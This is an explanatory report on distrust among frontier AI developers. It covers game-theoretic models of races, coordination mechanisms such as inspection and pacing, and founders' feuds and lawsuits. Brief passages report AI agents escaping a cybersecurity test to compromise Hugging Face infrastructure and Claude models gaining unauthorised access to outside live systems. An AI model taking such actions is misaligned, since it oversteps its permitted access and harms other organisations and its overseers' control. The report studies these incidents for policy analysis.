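# Why frontier AI developers distrust one another, and what that means for international coordination

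## The companies, the governments and what they would have to agree on

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable at the time. Only a handful of companies do this, nearly all in the United States and China. Several of their leaders have warned for years that such models could do catastrophic harm, and in the autumn of 2026 the heads of the largest American developers publicly called for the industry to slow down together. By December the United States had passed no law to make that happen. One common explanation is distrust. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) argues that the builders trust neither themselves nor one another to control the technology in an unregulated race.

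### The developers and the two governments

The newsletter writer Alberto judges in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that progress at the frontier comes mainly from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI with several colleagues to found it. Demis Hassabis co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, where he is also chief scientist. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, runs xAI (SpaceXAI in some recent reports), and Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta. Amodei said in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

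These men disagree about the dangers of AI. Pillay (2025) collected their stated views in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Musk has put the chance of human "annihilation" at 20%. Zuckerberg thinks the danger is that one company or government will control advanced AI, so he wants to spread it widely. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said the biggest risk could be missing out. A leader who shares Zuckerberg's or Pichai's view has little reason to accept a slowdown, even if he trusts the others to keep to it.

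The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. An agreement among American companies would not cover models such as Moonshot's K3. The trade publication Forkast reported that British and American government testers flagged K3 for significant cyber capabilities. K3 is also open-weight, so anyone can download and modify it, and Moonshot cannot take it back.

The governments in Washington and Beijing matter most because nearly every frontier developer answers to one or the other. The companies also need them because competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. That support has been hard to get. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe the White House as endorsing the companies' competition because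 it does not want to lose the American lead over China, though the two governments did agree in September 2026 to open a dialogue on AI.

### Frontier risk, self-improvement and pacing

Frontier risk is large-scale harm from the most capable models: loss of human control over them, major cyberattacks, or help with biological weapons. Until 2026, most arguments about it concerned systems that did not yet exist. That July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had got out of a cybersecurity test and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had run the agents with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure their full ability, according to Business Standard. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei nonetheless argues that within six to twelve months, a more capable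 swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He presents this as a worry rather than a calculation, and his company has a stake in the rules that would follow.

The worry is urgent for the developers because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. People still chose which problems to work on, and the company says that a system able to design its own successor does not exist yet. Outside critics doubt that one is near. In Scientific American's *Anthropic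 warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl speaks of a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa takes the coding figures to show only that the technology is helpful. Even if the critics are right, the developers' belief affects coordination, because a company that expects its research to compound will see each week of delay as a bigger loss than the last.

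The developers' proposed answer is pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says that companies would not halt training but would take the time they need to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes an analogy from the AI safety commentator Daniel Eth, in which a pause means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means leaving the brakes connected and not bolting a rocket engine to the back of the car unless someone can turn it off. It is unclear how anyone would measure the pace. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

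### Why acting alone achieves little

Any of these companies could in theory slow down alone, but Anthropic has argued against doing so, in a case summarised by scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai. A laboratory that stopped while its competitors continued would fall behind technically and commercially, and the world would be little safer because someone else would still build the dangerous model. A pause therefore makes sense only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions, with effective verification, meaning ways of checking that a party keeps an agreement without relying on its word. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, makes the same argument about both companies and countries, and adds that the tools for slowing everyone at once do not exist.

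AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a purely American slowdown would slow China as well, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. One way of drawing on them is distillation, in which a company trains one model on the outputs of another. This can copy much of the other model's ability cheaply.

Restraint may also spread by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterwards. His evidence is anecdotal, and the practices it concerns would set a competitor back far less than the months of progress a developer could lose by acting alone.

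### Distrust and rivalry

Distrust is the expectation that another party will deceive, act recklessly or break an agreement, while rivalry is the desire to win. The same people often feel both, but the remedies differ. When two companies would each rather slow down but fear that the other will secretly press on, an inspector they both trust could solve the problem. But if one of them simply wants to be first, the inspector will only confirm that it is racing.

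Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have built a model of a two-player race that distinguishes distrust from rivalry, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* In the case labelled Trust, both players prefer to pause but fear that the other will take advantage; in the case labelled Preemption, both race. The bigger the winner's advantage, the less room there is for any agreement. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" expresses the rivalry of the Preemption case. The remark does not address whether China would keep a promise, and better verification would not remove the rivalry.

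The public also distrusts the whole industry, and Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, calls this distrust the critical barrier to oversight. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, voiced it sharply when he dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups cannot. Such distrust matters much more to whether legislators will act on the companies' advice than to whether the companies believe one another.

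### Four things to distrust

One source of distrust is doubt about another party's aims. Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and to alter the balance of power among nations. Inspecting Chinese data centres would not settle that fear, because it is about what Beijing would do with a model built entirely within the rules. Suspicion also runs the other way. Scholars at Fudan University note how closely Amodei's policy proposals overlap with Anthropic's commercial interests.

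*How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), which condenses a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, reports that many of Altman's former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things. The complaint is third-hand and may be unfair, but competitors who believe it will want records where they might otherwise have accepted an assurance.

Developers also have reason to doubt one another's competence, since a company can sincerely promise to contain its models and still fail. What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face is alarming even if OpenAI acted in good faith. Anthropic's review of its own past tests found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, according to Business Standard.

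The last requirement is the ability to keep a promise under pressure from investors, successors or a government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in mid-2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. If Anthropic had promised a foreign inspector access, it would have had to break that promise or defy the order. Shareholders can also press a company to break its promises, though less dramatically, and Anthropic has had many shareholders since it went public in November 2026 in the largest public offering in history.

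Inspection is most useful for judging honesty and competence, because both leave evidence that an outsider can check. It is much less useful for judging aims or predicting what a future government will do.

### A ladder of coordination

Coordination means each party changes what it does on the understanding that the others will too. Its forms, roughly from weakest to strongest, are sharing incident reports, common tests, outside inspection, pacing and hard limits.

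Sharing incident reports is the least demanding kind of agreement. A company tells the others, or a government, when one of its models misbehaves. The report embarrasses the company and may reveal a weakness in its security. If the others keep quiet about their own failures, the company's reputation suffers, but it doesn't fall behind in the race. This may be why incident reporting has made progress first. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their 2026 incidents, and the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei applauds.

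Common tests would put every new model through the same checks before release. Business Standard reports that Musk has suggested developers give competitors early access to their models to look for security risks, and that Hassabis has proposed an industry standards body to do the testing. Under either proposal, a company would have to hand an unreleased product to outsiders and accept a later launch. Under Musk's, those outsiders would be the competitors best placed to copy it. A rival that skipped the tests, or trained a model to pass them, would gain some weeks of sales.

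Outside inspection puts a company's secrets at risk. Amodei wants each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They would check whether it follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff. But the inspectors would see training methods that a competitor would pay a lot for. Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, observed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by November the companies were letting evaluators in without the full access they had promised, partly because they had intellectual property to protect. Cheating also does a new kind of harm. A company that gives inspectors full access while a rival shows them a tidied-up version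 of its work has exposed its secrets and gained false reassurance about the rival, even if it has not yet slowed down.

Pacing could mean delaying a large training run, holding back a release, or waiting for further evaluations. Amodei has urged Congress to bar developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days, and says that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A waiting period of two or three months is therefore about as long as one company's lead over the next, so a single undetected violation could change which company is ahead. Violations might also be hard to detect. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where a model is training its successor looks, from outside, like one where a model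 is answering questions about recipes.

Hard limits cap what anyone may build. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman have called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", The Business Times reported. Amodei would let the government block particular training runs or releases, but he rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". A party that accepts a limit gives up whatever more capable systems would bring, including medical advances, revenue and military strength. If another party secretly exceeds the limit, and recursive self-improvement works as the developers expect, the party that complied may never catch up.

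The order is not strict. Amodei has his own four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons at the bottom to a full pause at the top. The ban is as firm a limit as any, but it is at the bottom, presumably because neither government has much to gain by breaking it. A party risks more by entering an agreement when the others badly want what they have promised to give up. The two upper rungs also depend on the one below them, because without checks, a promise to go slowly is only as reliable as the party making it.

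The evidence on how far distrust keeps the parties from reaching the upper rungs comes from game theory, the leaders' own words, the companies' record on their promises, the attempted slowdown of late 2026, diplomacy, experiments, the history of arms control and finance, and early work on inspection and verification. No single kind of evidence settles the question. Game theorists have to assume the motives that are in dispute, and leaders may speak for effect. Experiments use stand-ins for executives and presidents, and past agreements mostly covered things that were easier to count than progress in AI.

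## What game theory says about distrust in a race

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It distinguishes two situations, distrust and rivalry, in which two developers race although both would be better off if both went slowly. More trust can end the race only when the cause is distrust.

### One example, two games

Suppose two frontier developers each choose whether to pace or race. Their payoffs include everything a developer cares about, from profit to survival. If both pace, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. A developer that paces while the other races gets 0. The two situations differ only in the payoff to a developer that races while the other paces.

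| One developer's payoff | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If a developer gets 3 from racing alone, the game is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Each developer prefers to pace if it expects the other to, and otherwise prefers to race. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both pace and one where both race. In each, neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. If a developer gets 5 from racing alone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer then does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both paced than if both raced.

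Let p be the probability a developer assigns to its rival pacing. Pacing is then worth 4p on average. In the assurance game, racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so pacing is better only if p is above 2/3. A developer that puts p at 60% will race, even though it would prefer that both pace. Its rival may be reasoning the same way. In this game, distrust blocks cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is more than 4p even when p is 1. A developer that trusted its rival completely would still race, because it would get 5 rather than 4.

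### How detection replaces trust

Now suppose that the two developers agree to pace and let someone check. Let d be the chance that the checks expose a one-sided breach early enough for the injured party to start racing too, so that both end up with 2. The checks change two payoffs. Pacing against a racer now brings 2d on average, where it used to bring 0. Racing against a pacer brings 3 − d in the assurance game and 5 − 3d in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, pacing therefore pays if

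4p + 2d(1 − p) ≥ (3 − d)p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ (2 − 2d)/(3 − d).

With 5 − 3d in place of 3 − d, the condition for the prisoner's dilemma is p ≥ (2 − 2d)/(1 + d).

| Chance of timely detection (d) | Trust needed (p), assurance game | Trust needed (p), prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | no amount is enough |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

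Once d passes 1/3, racing alone brings less than 4, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. At d = 0.5, it reaches the point where the original assurance game stood without any checks. At 0.9, it hardly matters which game the developers started in. Better detection should also raise p itself, since each side knows that the other has less to gain by cheating.

Even with detection, two companies that are already racing could keep racing. When d is 0.9, a developer that is certain its rival will race gets 2 from racing and 1.8 from pacing.

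A high d is also hard to achieve, because d counts only breaches discovered in time. If American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, then an audit that uncovers a secret training run after half a year has a d close to zero, however thorough it is. The example also leaves out false alarms, and a mistaken report of cheating could start the race that the checks are meant to prevent.

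The injured party must also be willing to resume racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between two leading AI powers, finds that a government that discovers cheating in time restarts development if regaining its position is worth the extra cost and risk. In that model, both countries gain from the pause, and the gains can pay for verification, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret.

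### Five ways to make cooperation pay

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out the same calculation in general form in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They name five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate. High trust means a high p. Shared upside means a large payoff when both cooperate, the 4 in the example. Low exposure means losing little if the other side cheats, and low advantage means gaining little by cheating. Shared downside means that everyone does badly if nobody cooperates. Detection reduces exposure by raising the 0, and reduces advantage by lowering the 3 or 5.

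Some of these factors have no effect in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both developers come to see a mutual race as more dangerous, so that it pays 1 instead of 2. In the assurance game without detection, the trust needed falls from 2/3 to 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing now pays 4p + 1, which is still more than the 4p from restraint. A warning that races are dangerous will not slow a company that expects to profit from racing while the other holds back. To slow down, the company would have to believe that the technology is dangerous even to a developer far ahead of everyone else, because that belief lowers the payoff of 5 from racing alone.

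Askell and colleagues add that when one company shows it trusts another, the other has reason to trust it back, and that a visible loss of trust is returned in the same way. They also acknowledge that their model treats cooperation as all-or-nothing and every breach as deliberate, when a company might invest too little in safety without foreseeing the consequences. A competitor that sees only the breach may not be able to tell carelessness from bad faith.

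*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may also deter companies from working together on safety. That obstacle would remain even if p were 1.

### The security dilemma and costly signals

Distrust can grow between parties that mean each other no harm. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this in his 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. The neighbours arm in response, and the state takes their arming as a sign of hostility. Jervis argued that this security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. If either condition is absent, cautious states have a better chance of all being secure.

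A developer that speeds up because it fears a reckless rival looks reckless to that rival. Two conditions that worsen this kind of distrust may both hold in AI. The first is a reward for moving early, much like the one an advantage in attack creates in war, because a lead could be hard to reverse if research compounds. The second is that rivals may struggle to tell cautious work from threatening work, since chips used for safety research look much like chips used to develop a more capable model.

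Another political scientist, Andrew Kydd, built formal models of how parties can escape this, most fully in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In these models, each side knows its own payoffs but not the other's, which may be those of an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Trusting the other side means believing that it would return cooperation. A party can strengthen its rival's trust with a costly signal, an act that shows good intent because it requires a sacrifice that a party with bad intent would not make.

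Expense alone does not make an act a good signal, as the worked example shows. Suppose neither side can detect cheating, and a developer can persuade its rival to pace by first throwing away money. If the developer sincerely wants to pace, its payoff rises from 2 to 4, so it would give up as much as 2. If it plans to cheat, its payoff rises from 2 to 5, so it would give up as much as 3 and could outspend a sincere developer. A useful signal has to be more expensive for a developer that plans to cheat than for a sincere one.

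Delaying a training run might signal that a company doesn't intend to break away from its competitors, because a company that intends to pace itself loses little by the delay, while one that hopes to break away loses part of its head start. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run could count as such a signal if competitors can confirm it and rule out ordinary causes, such as a chip shortage.

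### What rivals know about each other's progress

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI, and they make no agreements that could be broken. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

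Enmity, e, corresponds to doubt about a rival's aims. An American official who thinks that a Chinese lead in AI would be catastrophic has an e near 1, however honest he thinks the Chinese are. Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model, and having fewer teams usually does too.

The surprise concerns information. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

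| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0 |
| Only their own capability | 1/3 |
| Everyone's capability | 5/12 |

A team that doesn't know either team's capability has little reason to skimp on safety. A team that knows only its own capability skimps if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when the other is weak too. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. Any more caution would tempt the runner-up to cut its own precautions and overtake. If the two are almost equal in capability, the leader takes almost no precautions.

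Low enmity is an exception. When e and µ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 0.67 if capabilities are public and 0.78 if each team knows only its own. It is still lowest, at 0.5, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, a higher score only improves a state's odds of winning, and a parameter called decisiveness, m, sets by how much. In the case the paper plots, which has high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. At that value, a state level with its rival could raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by giving up a tenth of the full range of safety. When m is lower, small leads matter less and public knowledge is safer,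 because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, but these don't test it, because they were chosen to match the model's four combinations of information and gap between competitors. In one case, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have calmed that race, but it intensified another. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Washington learned that its competitor was just ahead, which pushed President Eisenhower to hurry a delayed satellite programme.

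A developer that expects AI to speed up AI research probably thinks small leads are decisive. If so, publishing detailed measures of progress could make a close race worse. Both models concern what rivals know about capability, whereas the chance of detection in the worked example concerns whether a party is keeping an agreement. An inspector could report that a company is within the agreed limits without revealing how good its next model is, so inspection need not make the race worse. Armstrong and colleagues themselves point out that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

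### When danger restrains a race

A higher risk of disaster can change which game the developers are playing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two developers are either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe developers each get a payoff of 59, while a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets 5.4. With probability r, an unsafe developer suffers a disaster and loses everything. Otherwise, it gets 68 against another unsafe developer and 121.6 against a safe one.

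If the risk r is below about 0.13, both developers do better when both are unsafe, so they have nothing to agree on. Between 0.13 and 0.515 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. From there to about 0.921 it is an assurance game, and above that each developer prefers to be safe whatever the other does. Two executives who disagree only about the size of the risk can therefore believe they are in different games. One who thinks, as Pichai does, that the biggest risk could be missing out may see nothing to coordinate about, even with an honest colleague.

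This game assumes that a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. If it also ruined the careful developer, the 5.4 would shrink in the same proportion as the 68, and both developers acting unsafely would still be an equilibrium unless disaster were certain. In that case, a company that is sure its competitor will race gains no safety by holding back.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, reaches a different result. In its model, two firms face a common risk of disaster and can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate below that maximum, and the risk depends on how far the leading firm has gone beyond it. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the firms in this model can go on racing indefinitely if the risk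 is low but not if it is high, and pacing is harder to sustain when they can hide what their models can do. Even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, there is still an equilibrium in which both race.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into impatience, indifference to harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. None of these is distrust. A company with no competitors could still move too fast, because it would keep the profits while the public bore much of the risk.

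### More rivals, unequal rivals and repeated play

Most of these models have two players, while the real race has at least half a dozen. Suppose a developer in the assurance game faces four others, and one defector is enough to spoil the agreement. To pace, it needs a probability of 2/3 that all four others will too. If it judges them independently, it must be about 90% sure of each. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two identical players. It justifies this simplification as a fair picture of the United States and China, but notes that private companies and smaller states may make the race a game of many players.

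Another convenient assumption is that the rivals are equally strong. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), one country starts ahead, and how much a country improves its odds by racing while the other pauses depends on how uncertain the technology is. When there is little uncertainty and a small speed-up counts for a lot, racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82% if it is level with its rival, from 90% to about 98% if it is ahead, and from 10% to 33% if it is behind. On these numbers, the country behind has more to gain than the leader by breaking a pause.

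Whether the laggard would gamble also depends on how hostile the two competitors are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if they are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard will not use a risky technology until it has caught up. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, suggests a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can be self-enforcing, because each side loses something by walking away. But when the rewards of being first are high, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

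The worked example also has only one round, whereas real companies deal with each other repeatedly, and one that cheats can expect retaliation. If both companies pace until one cheats and then race forever, each does at least as well by pacing as by cheating, even in the prisoner's dilemma without inspection, provided the chance of another round is always at least 1/3. This result assumes that each company can see the other's past moves and that each round resembles the last. Askell and colleagues think that one-shot games generally make the prospects for cooperation look too bleak, but that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-shot game. If one breach could win a permanent lead, the threat of retaliation would not deter it.

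### Which game the developers are in

All these results depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show how much those payoffs depend on judgement. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that they think supporters of a race have in mind, where the payoffs are 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. They lower mutual racing to 1 because haste would raise several risks, including nuclear instability. They then lower racing alone to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate the losers, who could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Finally, they raise mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation could reduce the risks further.

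The result is an assurance game. By the method used above, the trust needed falls from an impossible amount to 1/3, although the two philosophers warn that only the order of the payoffs matters. Their final step is the least secure, because part of the extra value they give to restraint comes from international agreements with verification and enforcement, which would already have solved much of the problem. Their case against assuming the worst is stronger. A country that races because it thinks its opponent is bound to race may cause the opponent to do so.

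The same companies may be playing different games on different issues. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That would fit the ladder of coordination, since a company that reports an incident while others stay silent loses far less than one that slows down alone. But the labels describe how researchers wrote the scenarios and are not evidence of what any executive or president wants.

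Observers also cannot tell from the race itself which game a developer is playing. Without detection, a developer with assurance-game preferences and a p of 0.5 races, and so does a developer in a prisoner's dilemma. Both may say that they would slow down if the others did. Their behaviour differs once they have good reason to believe that a rival has really slowed. The developer in the assurance game then slows too, while the one in the prisoner's dilemma speeds ahead.

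## What company leaders have said about one another

A few executives judge how likely their rivals are to hold back, and several have described those rivals in emails, in court and in interviews. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all exist partly because their founders distrusted someone already building AI.

### Companies founded on suspicion

In May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation. Google had bought Hassabis's company, DeepMind, in 2014, and in December 2015 Altman and Musk helped to launch OpenAI as a nonprofit rival. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman by email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule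 the world philosophy". The public learned of these messages years later, from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Musk was objecting to Hassabis's goals, not accusing him of lying. Hassabis did favour a small, closed effort. According to VandeHei, he expected advanced AI to come from a laboratory governed by scientists and global leaders, which would show it to the public only after solving the big problems. Someone who trusted Hassabis might call that plan cautious, but Musk thought the danger lay in a single laboratory controlling the technology.

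OpenAI's founders soon suspected each other of the same ambition. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit arm, Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of a dictatorship under Hassabis, and would therefore not accept a structure that let Musk become a dictator himself. In the same email they told Altman that they did not understand why he so wanted to be chief executive, since his stated reasons had changed. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit. A few months later he proposed taking control of it, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it with Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused. Musk, who had given $38 million, left the board in 2018.

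Mint's *'Why argue with someone you don't trust?'* recounts that Amodei, his sister Daniela and nine other employees left OpenAI in 2020 to start Anthropic. His explanation has become more personal over time. In 2023, he stressed to Fortune that his group believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give a model good values. In a later interview, reported by The Decoder, he blamed the insincerity of OpenAI's leaders. He had led the development of the language model GPT-3, but the people above him made the decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. He said that working for someone who is "not an honest person" means contributing to something bad.

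Amodei may have become more candid, or more combative as the two companies began competing for the same customers. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, and its account starts with a disagreement about principles. Both explanations could be true, since a person can disagree with his boss about safety and also think him dishonest.

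In April 2023, Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its AI to lie and that he would build a "truth-seeking" alternative. He founded xAI that year.

Each of these founders responded to a leader he distrusted by starting another company. He then controlled one developer, but everyone else had to trust an additional competitor.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and the case later expanded to include Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. He accused them of stealing a charity by turning a nonprofit into a business. According to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and the reversal of a 2025 restructuring that had made OpenAI's for-profit arm a public benefit corporation.

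*Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers responded to Musk's lawsuit by arguing that nobody had made a binding agreement to keep OpenAI purely nonprofit, and that it had to become more commercial because advanced AI is so expensive to develop. Outside the courthouse, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

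After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors decided unanimously on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. They deliberated for less than two hours. Musk had three years to bring a claim for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, which put the cut-off dates at August 2021 and August 2022. He argued that he did not grasp the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. OpenAI said that someone so close to its early operations should have known long before.

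The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, because they found that Musk's claims were filed too late. Under the verdict form, they were to skip the question in that event, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the case. The verdict was advisory, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it. Musk is therefore right that nobody ruled on the merits. He goes too far when he says there is "no question" that Altman and Brockman enriched themselves by stealing a charity, because the court made no such finding.

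The litigation continues. Musk and xAI also claim that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out competitors by restricting where OpenAI's investors can put their money and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. Gonzalez Rogers doubts these claims, given how fierce competition in AI is, but she asked both sides for fuller arguments. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition and interference with its business prospects, and Musk and xAI deny both. In July 2026 Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. Musk had asked her for a separate judgment that would let him appeal his defeat immediately. Mondaq reports that by mid-August she had not granted it and he had not filed a notice of appeal.

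Musk's companies have brought other cases. xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI's staff. According to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), a San Francisco judge dismissed that suit in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former engineer, Xuechen Li, to steal anything. xAI has appealed. Koenig (2026) reported in *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case* that X Corp and xAI were still pressing a suit in Texas in October over the deal that put ChatGPT into Apple's devices. Companies that meet in court this often have a reason to share little with each other about their safety problems, because whatever they share could be used as evidence in court.

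The main suit made public documents that competitors can read. In an October 2022 email, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Altman as saying that the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Trying to hold back new competitors is ordinary business, and the email contains no lie, though a competitor could take it as proof that OpenAI's openness was a tactic. Lawyers also search an opponent's files for sentences like this one and have no reason to look for routine emails in which an executive keeps his word.

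### Amodei's case against Altman

Other former colleagues besides Amodei have doubted Altman. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees protested, and he returned within days. WilmerHale, a law firm OpenAI hired to review the dismissal, later found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but that his conduct did not require his removal.

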